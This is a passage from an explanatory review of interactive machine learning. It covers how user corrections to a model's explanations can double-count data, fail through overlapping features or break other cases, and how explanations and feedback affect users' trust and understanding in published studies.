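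Editing rules in the CoExplain experiment similarly made predictions less accurate on data like the model's training data and more accurate on data from another population, though this gain was not statistically significant.

Removing a spurious feature also can't help unless the feature influences the model. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) recommend that researchers who plant a spurious feature verify that the model has learned to rely on it. They can do this by comparing the model with one trained on the original data. Differences in how much models rely on the spurious feature may explain some conflicting results, such as those on pruning concepts.

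Idahl and colleagues also warn that experiments overstate the value of explanations when they show people only the cases that contain the fault. They removed every negative sentence with the word "movie" from a collection of film reviews and trained a model on the rest. The model's accuracy on test sentences containing "movie" was 47.5%, about the same as guessing. Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences were affected, though. Someone who read ten explanations chosen at random would have less than a 29% chance of meeting even one affected sentence:

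1 − (1 − 0.033)¹⁰ = 0.29

Overall accuracy can hide the value of such a repair. If a correction raised accuracy on sentences containing "movie" from 47.5% to 90%, overall accuracy would rise by at most 1.4 percentage points (0.033 × 42.5), because only 3.3% of sentences are affected. Researchers need to report results for the affected cases separately and let participants look for the fault among ordinary cases.

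People can also repair misleading training data directly. In *EXMOS* (2024), healthcare experts adjusted a model that predicts diabetes by changing its training data, either by hand or with automatic corrections. Some explanations described the model as a whole, and others described the data it had learned from. Explanations of the model alone were not enough to show the experts what to do. Explanations of the data were better, particularly for understanding how an adjustment had changed the system, and combining both kinds was the most effective and efficient.

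These findings help a designer decide what to show experts who will correct a model. They compare one kind of explanation with another, so a hospital can't use them to determine whether its experts would improve predictions more by correcting existing records or by spending the same time labelling new ones.

### Conditions tested and conditions inferred

The experiments support some conclusions directly. Others are reasonable guesses that combine results from different studies:

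| Condition | What experiments found | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Few labelled examples | People's words improved classifiers that had 24 labelled messages | Words are a better use of the same time than labels when the model can use its full vocabulary |
| Many labelled examples | Removing words did not help on average with 400 training reviews, and did harm in simulations with 5,000 documents | Removals based on the model's reasons would do no better |
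| A known spurious feature, with different data in use | Removing misleading words improved accuracy on web pages | More labels from the original source would not have done the same |
| Many features | No experiment here changed the number of features while keeping the feedback the same | Each correction matters less in a larger model |

A correction, good or bad, should have more effect in a model with fewer features. The practitioners who judged film-review words could change 56 of about 6,460 features, while EluciDebug's users controlled every word in models with about 36 features. The comparison is loose because the two studies also used different tasks, algorithms and tools. The number of features also tends to grow with the amount of data, since more documents contain more different words. A study that varies only the number of documents may therefore also change the number of features.

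The third row combines two conditions because the LIME experiment combined them. The contributors' names were spurious because the web pages came from a different source.

An experiment could settle the main question by giving one group time to correct a model through its explanations, giving another group the same time to label examples, and then testing both models in conditions that the training data no longer represent. Chen and colleagues came close when they estimated labelling time for CoExplain, but a program supplied the labels, and the people who made the edits had already seen the rule that the program followed.

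## Why can a sensible correction make a model worse?

A sensible correction can make a model worse in three ways, even when the person making it knows the subject well. The person may agree with a chance pattern in the data that the model has learned, and the program then counts the agreement as new evidence. Another feature may carry the same information as the one the person changes. Or the person may fix one case without seeing how the change affects other cases.

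### Counting the same data twice

Suppose the email sorter's archive has five messages that contain the word "tired", and four of them happen to be about hockey. The program estimates an 80% chance that "tired" helps tell the two sports apart, and shows its owner this figure. She thinks hockey is exhausting, so she answers that 80% sounds right.

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so a program that treats her answer as independent gets 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%, which is higher than either her figure or its own. But she had no opinion about "tired" until she saw the estimate, so the program has counted the same five messages twice.

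*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem called *double use of data*, in which a program shows a person its training data or something learned from them, asks for feedback, and then treats the reply as independent of the data. Correcting a model through its explanation always involves the first two steps, so only the third, treating the reply as independent, can be avoided.

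Relying on scores to choose corrections can cause the same problem. Suppose the owner removes ten useless words, one at a time, checking the score on 100 development messages after each removal. By luck, each removal makes the sorter get one more or one fewer message right. If five removals raise the score and she keeps only those, the score rises by five points, but the sorter is no better on new messages. Something similar may have happened in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, where the practitioners' development score rose by four points while their test score fell slightly.

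The usual safeguard is a test set that nobody looks at until the editing is over. Its labelled examples can't be used to guide the edits or train the model. With 100 test messages and an accuracy of 77%, the standard error is about four percentage points, as large as many of the gains an editor might hope for. Reducing it to one point would take about 1,800 messages.

An editor can check progress along the way on a protected set if each check reveals little about that set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a method for this called Thresholdout, which compares the score on the training data with the score on the protected data. If the two are close, it returns the training score. Otherwise it returns the protected score with random noise added. After returning a fixed number of these noisy scores, it stops answering.

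Even a reusable test set becomes unreliable with enough use. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of false ideas it can handle grows only with the square of its size, so researchers should confirm their findings on separate data before publishing them. Wu and colleagues suggest building such a set into editing tools but did not try it.

### Discounting an answer for what the person saw

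Daee and colleagues let people see the program's estimates and correct for their influence afterwards. They assume that a person combines the estimate with their own knowledge by the rules of probability. The program can then work backwards to what the person added:

evidence from the person = odds in their answer / odds in the estimate they saw

For "tired", this gives 4/4 = 1, so the owner's agreement changes nothing. The table compares this method with treating answers as independent:

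| Program's estimate | Person's answer | Result if independent | Result if discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 80% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% | 90% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 80% |

For a single word, the discounted result equals the person's answer, because the method assumes the person has already taken the estimate into account. Discounting therefore weakens agreement but strengthens disagreement, as the last two rows show.

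The researchers tested the method on Amazon reviews of kitchen products. A linear model learned from 500 reviews to predict each reviewer's rating, from one to five stars. It could use 824 words and phrases, and having more of these than reviews makes overfitting likely. Forty-eight students and researchers used sliders to judge how likely each of 70 keywords was to be relevant. For some participants the sliders started at zero, and for others at the program's estimate. Three participants were excluded, leaving 45.

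The scores are average squared errors on 4,649 other reviews, so lower is better:

| Sliders started at | No feedback | Answers used directly | Answers discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (23 people) | 1.835 | 1.749 | – |
| The program's estimate (22 people) | 1.835 | 1.744 | 1.705 |

Direct feedback helped, so using the data twice did not cancel out the benefit of people's knowledge. Discounting made the improvement about 40% larger, and it lowered the error for each of the 22 people. The gains were small in practice. The typical error was 1.35 stars without feedback, 1.32 with direct feedback and 1.31 after discounting.

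People seemed to follow the program's estimates. The correlation between their answers and the program's was 0.46 when they saw the estimates and 0.33 when they did not. The program badly underrated "recommend", giving it a 16% chance of being relevant. People who saw this figure answered 74% on average, compared with 84% for those who didn't see it.

It is less clear that discounting worked by removing double use. If one person had given that average answer of 74% for "recommend", direct feedback would have raised the program's estimate only to 35%, while discounting would have raised it to 74%. So part of the gain may come from giving more weight to people when they disagreed with the program. Applying the formula to the group that saw no estimates would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Daee and colleagues did not do this.

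Discounting may also remove too much. People who saw no estimates still agreed somewhat with the program, presumably because both were partly right. Discounting reduced the correlation from 0.46 to about zero, so it probably removed some of this independent agreement along with the agreement that came from copying. Ten of the 22 people said they had not considered the estimates much, and the formula discounted their answers too.

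Other methods allow for people being wrong for any reason. *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction* (2016), which Daee and colleagues built on, models how reliable a person's feedback is. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) reviews algorithms that learn from a teacher whose feedback about features sometimes breaks the agreed rules. The algorithms have a guaranteed limit on mistakes, which depends on how often the teacher breaks the rules. This limit is proved mathematically for an idealised teacher, not measured in studies of people.

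The order in which people see a model's mistakes could also distort their feedback. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked where a classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to accept the box or move it. Some saw most of the wrong boxes early and others saw them late. The order had only a small and inconsistent effect on how accurately people placed the boxes.

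That is reassuring for corrections that people can check by eye, but they cannot check the relevance of "tired" that way. The classifier was also fictitious, so the experiments could not measure how the corrections would have affected a real model.

### Correcting one of two overlapping features

Dave's name and his email address nearly always appear together. Suppose that the sorter uses both, and that each has a weight of 0.5. A message from Dave then gets 1.0 toward hockey. The owner wants the sender to stop counting, but notices only the name:

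| What the owner does | Weight on name | Weight on address | Dave's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sets the name to zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deletes the name and retrains | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The direct edit halves the joint effect, but retraining restores it, because the address predicts hockey as well as the name did. This undoes the correction without any error message. A test score would not reveal the problem, since it would stay the same, but comparing the predictions from before the edit with those after retraining would show that they had hardly changed.

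The weights can mislead an editor. Any two weights that add up to 1 give the same predictions here, so the data don't determine how to divide the total. Training usually penalises large weights, which favours an even split because 0.5² + 0.5² is 0.5, while 1² + 0² is 1. With little or no penalty, training might produce +3 for the name and −2 for the address. An owner might reasonably think the −2 had the wrong sign and set it to zero. Dave's messages would then get +3 toward hockey instead of +1.

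Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that different training algorithms can produce equally accurate additive models whose curves differ or even contradict each other. So a curve that looks wrong to an expert may reflect the choice of algorithm more than the data.

### Choosing between a direct edit and retraining

Whether to edit the model directly or retrain it depends on why the person wants to remove the feature. Imagine a hospital model that gives a patient's ear temperature and forehead temperature a weight of 0.5 each. A nurse removes the forehead reading because the ear thermometer is more reliable. After a direct edit, fever counts for half as much, and the model may miss sick patients. Retraining gives the ear reading a weight of 1, as the nurse intended.

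In Dave's case, the owner objects to the information itself, so retraining defeats her purpose. She has to find and remove every feature that identifies him.

When features overlap only partly, retraining can spread the fault to other cases. Suppose that the sorter gives Dave's name a weight of 2 and the word "cheers" a weight of 0, since the word has nothing to do with either sport. Dave wrote 80% of the messages that contain "cheers" and 10% of the others. If the owner deletes his name and retrains by linear regression with "cheers" as the only other feature, the word takes over part of his effect:

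new weight on "cheers" = 2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.4

The sorter now scores Anna's baseball messages that end in "cheers" closer to hockey, although it sorted them correctly before. A direct edit would have left the weight on "cheers" at zero.

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, recommend the equivalent of a direct edit for sensitive features such as gender. They keep the feature during training so that no other feature has to stand in for it, then give everyone the same value for it at prediction time. They prove that, for models in which the sensitive feature acts separately from the others, this method with an adjusted cut-off yields the most accurate classifier that meets their definition of fairness. The sorter might need this adjustment too, because removing +2 from all of Dave's messages lowers the sorter's average score.

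The method cannot help the owner when two features are nearly identical. The model already assigned half of the effect to Dave's address during training, so ignoring his name leaves that half in place.

Retraining can increase the effect someone wants to remove. In a simulation in *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), two features together revealed which group a person belonged to. Removing one feature and retraining the classifier raised a measure of discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%.

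A person can also adjust a feature instead of deleting it. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), lenders usually remove a feature that reveals an applicant's race or age, which makes predictions less accurate. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, gives the example of trimming the length of an applicant's credit history so that it no longer reveals age but still provides some information about risk. The paper's method learns such adjustments automatically and penalizes large ones. On synthetic and public data, models predicted better with the adjusted features than with those features removed. To use the method, a lender must know or estimate which group each person in the training data belongs to. The method also examines one feature at a time, so it could miss a pair like the one in the 2019 simulation.

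### Fixing one case and breaking others

Anna writes that her hockey team shared a pitcher of beer after the match. The only word in her message that the sorter knows is "pitcher", with a weight of −1.5, so the message goes into the baseball folder. The owner raises the weight to +0.5, which fixes the mistake. But 20 baseball messages also contain "pitcher":

| Messages | Score before | Score after |
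|---|---|---|
| Anna's hockey message | −1.5 (wrong) | +0.5 (right) |
| 12 baseball messages with "pitcher" only | −1.5 (right) | +0.5 (wrong) |
| 8 baseball messages with "pitcher" and "inning" | −3.5 (right) | −1.5 (right) |

The edit fixes the sorting of one message but causes 12 others to be sorted wrongly. No other weight on "pitcher" would solve the problem, because the sorter cannot distinguish Anna's message from those 12. The owner needs a new feature. If she adds "beer" with a weight of +2.0, Anna's message scores +0.5 and the baseball messages keep their scores unless they mention beer.

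Even when people choose the right feature, they find it hard to judge how much it should count. Wu and colleagues limited their experiment to keeping or removing words because earlier research had found that people are poor at assigning weights. In the CoExplain study by Chen and colleagues, people who edited rules by hand were often unsure about thresholds and averaged 3.6 rounds of editing, compared with 1.6 for those who had the program's help.

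Correcting a model on some cases can do little to improve it on related ones. *PersonaEdit* (2026) tested edits that adapt a language model to an individual user's answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 49.6 percentage points on the cases used for editing. On other cases about the same topic, it rose by only 1.6 points, and it fell in four of ten comparisons. Language models are opaque, so the gap may not be the same size for edits to word weights.

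### Comparing the safeguards

Undo in EluciDebug and the edit history in GAM Changer let people reverse a bad edit, but only once they have noticed it. Five other safeguards can help them notice it or limit the damage:

| Safeguard | What it can catch | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched test set | Gains that exist only on data the editor has seen | Labelled cases that nobody can learn from | Exposed the false gain in the experiment by Wu and colleagues |
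| Discounted feedback | Agreement copied from the program | A record of what each person saw, and an assumption about how they reasoned | Lower error for all 22 people in one study |
| Preview of changed predictions | Damage to other cases, and corrections that retraining has undone | Time to read and judge the changes | Mixed, from tools with live updates |
| Limits on the size of edits | Large mistakes | Weaker or slower good corrections | Indirect |
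| Second reviewer | One person's oversights | At least some of a second person's time | No measured benefit in these experiments |

A preview would have shown the owner that 13 messages were about to move to the hockey folder, and she could have opened a few to check. But a preview helps only if people can tell a good change from a bad one. The YourNews students saw their recommendations change with every edit, and their edits still made the recommendations worse.

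A preview should also show predictions, not a running score, which would encourage people to fit the development data.

A program might limit edits by, for example, letting a weight move by at most 0.5 at a time. "Pitcher" could then go only from −1.5 to −1.0, which causes no new errors on baseball messages but doesn't fix Anna's message either. The owner would also need four edits to bring Dave's original weight of +1.8 down to zero.

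Some evidence favours treating feedback as a suggestion. In a 2009 experiment by Stumpf and colleagues, combining people's words with the classifier's own predictions worked better than imposing fixed constraints, though the two methods also differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues tested a different kind of limit in 2026. CoExplain's similarity sliders restrict how far the program can change a person's rules, not how far the person can change the model. Participants chose their own settings, so the study cannot show which setting works best. One participant turned structural similarity down to the minimum, and another kept both sliders high to protect a belief.

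Limiting or discounting corrections also takes some control away from users, which conflicts with EluciDebug's principle of always honouring feedback. A program that weakens corrections should at least show how much of each one it has applied.

Of the possible safeguards, having a second person review the edits has the weakest evidence. In the GAM Changer trial on sepsis, three researchers discussed a physician's edits, but nobody measured whether the discussion improved the model. In the studies by Daee et al., Wu et al. and Chen et al., people edited alone.

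The benefit would depend on how independent the reviewer is of the first person. If each would approve a harmful edit 30% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve it 9% of the time. If both have seen the same misleading estimate for "tired", they are likely to make the same mistake. Reviewers may also approve too readily, as CoExplain's users did when they accepted about 90% of the program's suggestions. Asking the reviewer to judge the word before seeing the program's estimate or the first person's edit would make the two opinions more independent.

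## How do explanations and feedback change users' trust and understanding?

Explanations tend to lower people's trust in a poor model, and complete, truthful explanations help them understand how a model works. Giving feedback raised trust in one experiment and lowered it in others. In most of these experiments the model ignored the feedback, so only people's opinions could change.

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. They measure understanding by asking people how the model works and scoring their answers. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how well the model works, so low trust is appropriate when a model is often wrong.

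### Two experiments with a model that did not change

In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues tested how people react to seeing a model's reasons and to being able to respond. In two online experiments with 180 people each, participants imagined deciding whether to use a program to sort their boss's email into hockey and baseball, and reviewed its predictions for 20 messages.

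Half of the participants saw the three most influential words in each message highlighted. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third gave instance feedback by confirming or correcting each message's folder, and a third gave feature feedback by choosing three useful words and the sport they indicated. There were six groups of 30. In the first experiment, the model was trained on 16 messages and classified 76.5% of the test messages correctly. In the second, it was trained on 200 messages and classified 94.4% correctly.

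The researchers told people who gave feedback that the program would learn from it after the twentieth message. The program never did so during the study, and nobody saw a new prediction. The answers therefore show how people felt about a model that had not changed. The table gives the share who agreed, at least slightly, that they would be frustrated using the model or would trust it:

| Explanation | Feedback | Frustrated, weaker model | Trusting, weaker model | Trusting, stronger model |
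|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 50% | 57% | 90% |
| No | Instance | 27% | 73% | 70% |
| No | Feature | 23% | 77% | 63% |
| Yes | None | 73% | 30% | 73% |
| Yes | Instance | 62% | 38% | 77% |
| Yes | Feature | 48% | 45% | 83% |

With the weaker model, explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, while feedback did the reverse. People who saw explanations but could not give feedback were the most frustrated. The effects of explanations and feedback on frustration seem simply to add up, although Smith-Renner and colleagues had predicted that seeing faults without being able to fix them would be especially frustrating. Explanations raised frustration by 23 percentage points among people who could not give feedback, and by 35 and 25 points in the two groups that could. The statistical test showed no interaction between the two.

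Some of the frustration may have come from how the program chose words to highlight. It picked those whose probabilities differed most between the two folders, whichever folder they favoured, so a message filed under hockey could have "pitcher" highlighted as a reason. The researchers note that this happened more often with the weaker model.

Few people were frustrated with the stronger model, and neither explanations nor feedback changed this significantly. Trust depended on the combination of explanations and feedback. People who had to choose words as feedback without seeing the model's own words trusted it less than people who had neither explanations nor feedback (63% compared with 90%). This was the only difference between two groups that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback without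 knowing why the model needs it.

Many people expected the model to improve even when they had given it no feedback. After using the weaker model, 76% of those who had given feature feedback expected better results on new messages, compared with 59% of those who had given instance feedback and 47% of those who had given none. When asked how the model would now handle a message it had misfiled earlier, 53% of the 60 people who had given no feedback thought it would get the message right. Only 13% pointed out that it had nothing to learn from.

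Every participant had also told the researchers the correct folder for each message. The program did not receive these answers, but some participants may have thought it did. Others had mistaken ideas about machine learning. One wrote that the machine "gains consciousness".

After the study, the researchers applied the feedback to the models and measured their accuracy. Feature feedback raised the weaker model's accuracy to 86.2% on average, and instance feedback raised it to 83.6%. The stronger model reached 95.8% with feature feedback and 95.1% with instance feedback. Both kinds of feedback covered the same 20 messages, but feature feedback probably took longer because it meant choosing three words rather than confirming a folder. Explanations changed how people felt about the model in these experiments, but people who had seen them gave feedback that was almost exactly as useful as everyone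 else's.

### Redrawing boxes and rewriting word lists

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that giving feedback lowered trust. In the experiment, 153 people reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds. Boxes on each photograph marked the faces that a program had supposedly found, but the researchers had placed them by hand. One group deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, believing that the program would learn from their corrections between rounds. The other group only judged whether the boxes on each photograph were right, and believed that their answers would go to the researchers.

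The researchers fixed the program's accuracy in advance. For some people it rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, for some it stayed at 80%, and for others it fell from 90% to 70%. Each person saw 18 mistakes in total. People who redrew boxes gave lower estimates of the program's accuracy and trusted it less, even when its accuracy was rising.

Honeycutt and colleagues had expected trust to depend on whether the program seemed to respond to users' feedback. Earlier research on human teams had found that people trust a leader more when the leader considers their input and less when it is ignored. The researchers suggest that redrawing boxes instead made the program's mistakes easier to remember, because people spent more time on those mistakes.

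The two groups had differed in what they did and in what they believed about the program. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated these factors by adding two more groups. One redrew boxes without expecting the program to learn, and the other only judged the photographs but expected it to learn. Accuracy stayed at 80% for everyone.

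Among the 107 participants, believing the program would learn made no significant difference. Compared with those who only judged the photographs, those who redrew boxes thought the program had changed for the worse, but their trust in it and their estimates of its accuracy were not significantly lower. The paper's abstract still reports that feedback lowered both, a conclusion the 2020 results support better than the new ones. The 2026 analysis is not an independent replication, because it reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups.

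The same paper describes two new experiments, with 144 crowd workers and 94 students. Participants reviewed passages that a classifier had sorted into history and computer science, and everyone saw the five words that had contributed most to each decision. Some gave no feedback, some corrected the classifier's answers, and others also rewrote its list of words. To give people something to correct, the researchers had made "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" count toward history.

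Neither kind of feedback significantly changed trust or estimated accuracy. In both experiments, people's estimates of the classifier's accuracy rose between the first round and the last, although its real accuracy stayed at 80%. The second experiment varied the order of the passages, so no single order caused the rise.

Honeycutt and colleagues think the type of correction explains the different results. A box either contains a face or does not, so redrawing it feels like cleaning up after a faulty program. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, so changing the list may feel more like teaching the program their own view.

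That is plausible but untested. The researchers note that they never varied how subjective the task was within one experiment, and that the text classifier gave explanations while the face detector did not. Their experiments also required participants to give feedback, whereas people using an ordinary program can usually ignore its mistakes.

### Explanations while a model is learning

In an experiment reported in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020), the model learned from its users' answers. Thirty-six people judged from census profiles whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. The program selected the profiles with the least certain predictions and retrained the model after every answer.

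Each participant taught two models, in random order, by judging 20 profiles for each. The early model had started with only two labelled examples, while the later one had already learned from 200 more. Twelve people saw only the profiles, another 12 also saw the model's answers, and the remaining 12 saw both the answers and a chart of the features behind them. The table compares the first and last of these groups, with trust on a scale from 1 to 5:

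| | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after teaching, profiles only | 67.0% | 80.4% |
| Trust, profiles only | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Accuracy after teaching, with explanations | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Trust, with explanations | 2.4 | 3.0 |

People who saw only the profiles trusted the early and later models about equally, even though the later one was 13 points more accurate. Those who saw explanations trusted the later model more than the early one. The two groups trusted the later model about equally, so explanations improved calibration mainly by lowering trust in the early model. This fits the results for the weaker email sorter.

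Whether explanations helped people's judgement depended on how well they could already do the task. Before their experiment, Ghai and colleagues tested how well participants could judge incomes. Those who did well gave more accurate labels when they saw explanations than when they saw only the model's answers. Those who did badly gave less accurate labels with explanations and agreed more often with wrong predictions. These results need repeating because each group had only 12 people, but they suggest that an explanatory chart can persuade people who know too little to question it.

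Participants could also comment on the explanations, and most often they asked for a feature to count more or less. One participant thought marital status should count less. The program learned only from their labels, so it could not use these comments.

### Why feedback raised trust in one experiment

Feedback increased trust only in Smith-Renner and colleagues' weaker model, perhaps partly because of when they asked about trust. Their participants rated the program after it had supposedly learned from them but before they had seen any new predictions. Participants who expected it to improve might have said they would trust it with their boss's email because they were thinking of the improved version. Honeycutt and colleagues asked about trust after the last round, when the face detector had supposedly learned twice and participants had seen it make more mistakes.

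The studies agree more on how people judge a model's accuracy. People who gave feature feedback to the weaker email sorter rated its accuracy lower than people who gave none, although they trusted it more. Correcting a model in detail may therefore make its faults more noticeable, as it seemed to do with the face detector. Whether trust also falls could depend on whether people think they have fixed those faults.

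The results for the stronger email sorter are also closer to those for the face detector. In both cases, people did detailed work for a program that did not explain its predictions, and they trusted it less than did people who were asked to do less. An experiment that measured trust before and after a real update, with and without explanations, would test these possibilities.

### How researchers score understanding

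In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues studied whether people need an accurate mental model of a program to control it. They built AuPair, an internet radio service that chose songs from a library of more than 36,000. Users could tell it that a song was too mellow, ask for more garage rock or exclude music from the 1980s.

The 62 participants, only one of whom was familiar with computer science, used AuPair at home over five days. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on its controls, and half had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it identified similar artists and where the words describing their music came from.

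On the first and last days, participants answered six multiple-choice questions. Each described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. To identify guesses, the researchers also asked how many of the options the person could rule out. They calculated each person's score as follows:

score = c₁k₁ + c₂k₂ + … + c₆k₆

Here c is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and k is the person's confidence, from 1 to 4. Someone who answers four questions correctly with a confidence of 4 and two questions wrongly with a confidence of 2 scores 16 − 4 = 12. Scores range from −24, for someone who answers every question wrongly with a confidence of 4, to 24.

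People who had the longer lesson scored higher on both days. Neither group's average changed significantly in between, so five days of using AuPair did not, on average, make up for the shorter lesson. The participants whose scores rose most were more likely to get AuPair working to their satisfaction.

This link doesn't show that understanding caused the better results. People who experimented successfully with the controls would have improved their stations and learned how AuPair worked. The questions were about which action to take, so they partly tested skill with the controls. Success was measured by the listeners' own satisfaction, which is reasonable for music, but a satisfied user of a medical model could still be wrong. EluciDebug users with better mental models also tended to have better classifiers, although the correlation was modest.

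A person had taught AuPair's users how it worked. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) asked how much a program's own explanations should include. They distinguished soundness (truthfulness) from completeness, and both later became design principles for EluciDebug.

The music recommender found people with similar tastes among 200,000 listeners, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. The soundest explanations described some of the actual trees, while the least sound replaced all 100 with a single rule about one feature, such as how danceable a song was. The most complete explanations showed all 15 similar listeners, the program's confidence and a diagram of the whole process, while the least complete showed five listeners and left out the confidence and the diagram.

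Seventeen people each received one of four combinations on paper, listened to up to eight recommended songs, and said why they thought the program had chosen each one. The researchers counted each person's correct statements from the session and a questionnaire, subtracted the incorrect ones, and scaled the result to between 0 and 10.

People who saw the fullest explanations achieved three of the four highest scores, and in the questionnaire only they correctly described how the program chose songs. Most people who saw explanations of medium soundness and completeness were among the lowest scorers. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to work best, because the fullest might overwhelm people. They concluded that completeness matters more than soundness, but that very unsound explanations are harder to follow and lose people's trust.

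These findings are only suggestive because each combination had about four people. A longer explanation also gives people more correct things to repeat. The participants could not adjust the recommender, so the study cannot show whether the people who understood it best would also have been best at controlling it.

### When a feeling of control is justified

People may also be more willing to use a model if they can change it. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it would still have helped them. Their 2018 paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly, according to a summary by Honeycutt and colleagues.

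Letting people adjust an algorithm can benefit them even if their changes make it less accurate. Suppose a manager's sales forecasts are off by 20 units on average and an algorithm's are off by 15. If the manager will use the algorithm only when allowed to adjust it, and the adjustments increase its error to 16, the forecasts are still better than the manager's own. But if the algorithm's error were 25, letting the manager adjust it would encourage them to use an algorithm that is less accurate than their own judgement.

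People can also feel in control when they have no influence. In the 2026 face-detection experiment, people who were told that the program learned from them rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" at 4.71 out of 7 on average, although the program ignored everything they did. In the 2020 study, people who saw accuracy rise were more convinced that the program was using their corrections than people who saw it stay the same, although the researchers had planned the rise.

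Users can also influence a model's results even when it seems not to follow their instructions. This happened with the early prototype that blended the word weights users chose with its own.

A user's feeling of control is justified when their correction changes the model as they intended. The owner of the email sorter can check this by setting the weight on Dave's name to zero, seeing which of his messages move, then undoing the change to see whether they move back. If the program retrains on new labels at the same time, she needs to compare it with a copy that received the labels but not her correction. Otherwise she may think her correction caused an improvement that came from the labels.

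Passing this test does not mean the model has improved. LIMEADE's users felt more in control and did influence the recommender, but its recommendations were not measurably better.

To measure how much of users' sense of control is justified, a designer could give some users a version that ignores their corrections, and tell them so afterwards. If users rated their control at 5.5 out of 7 with the working version and 4.7 with the other, only the difference of 0.8 would reflect the program's response to their corrections. The designer could also ask users to predict which messages a correction will move before they make it. Users who predict correctly understand what their corrections do, even if their questionnaire answers suggest otherwise.
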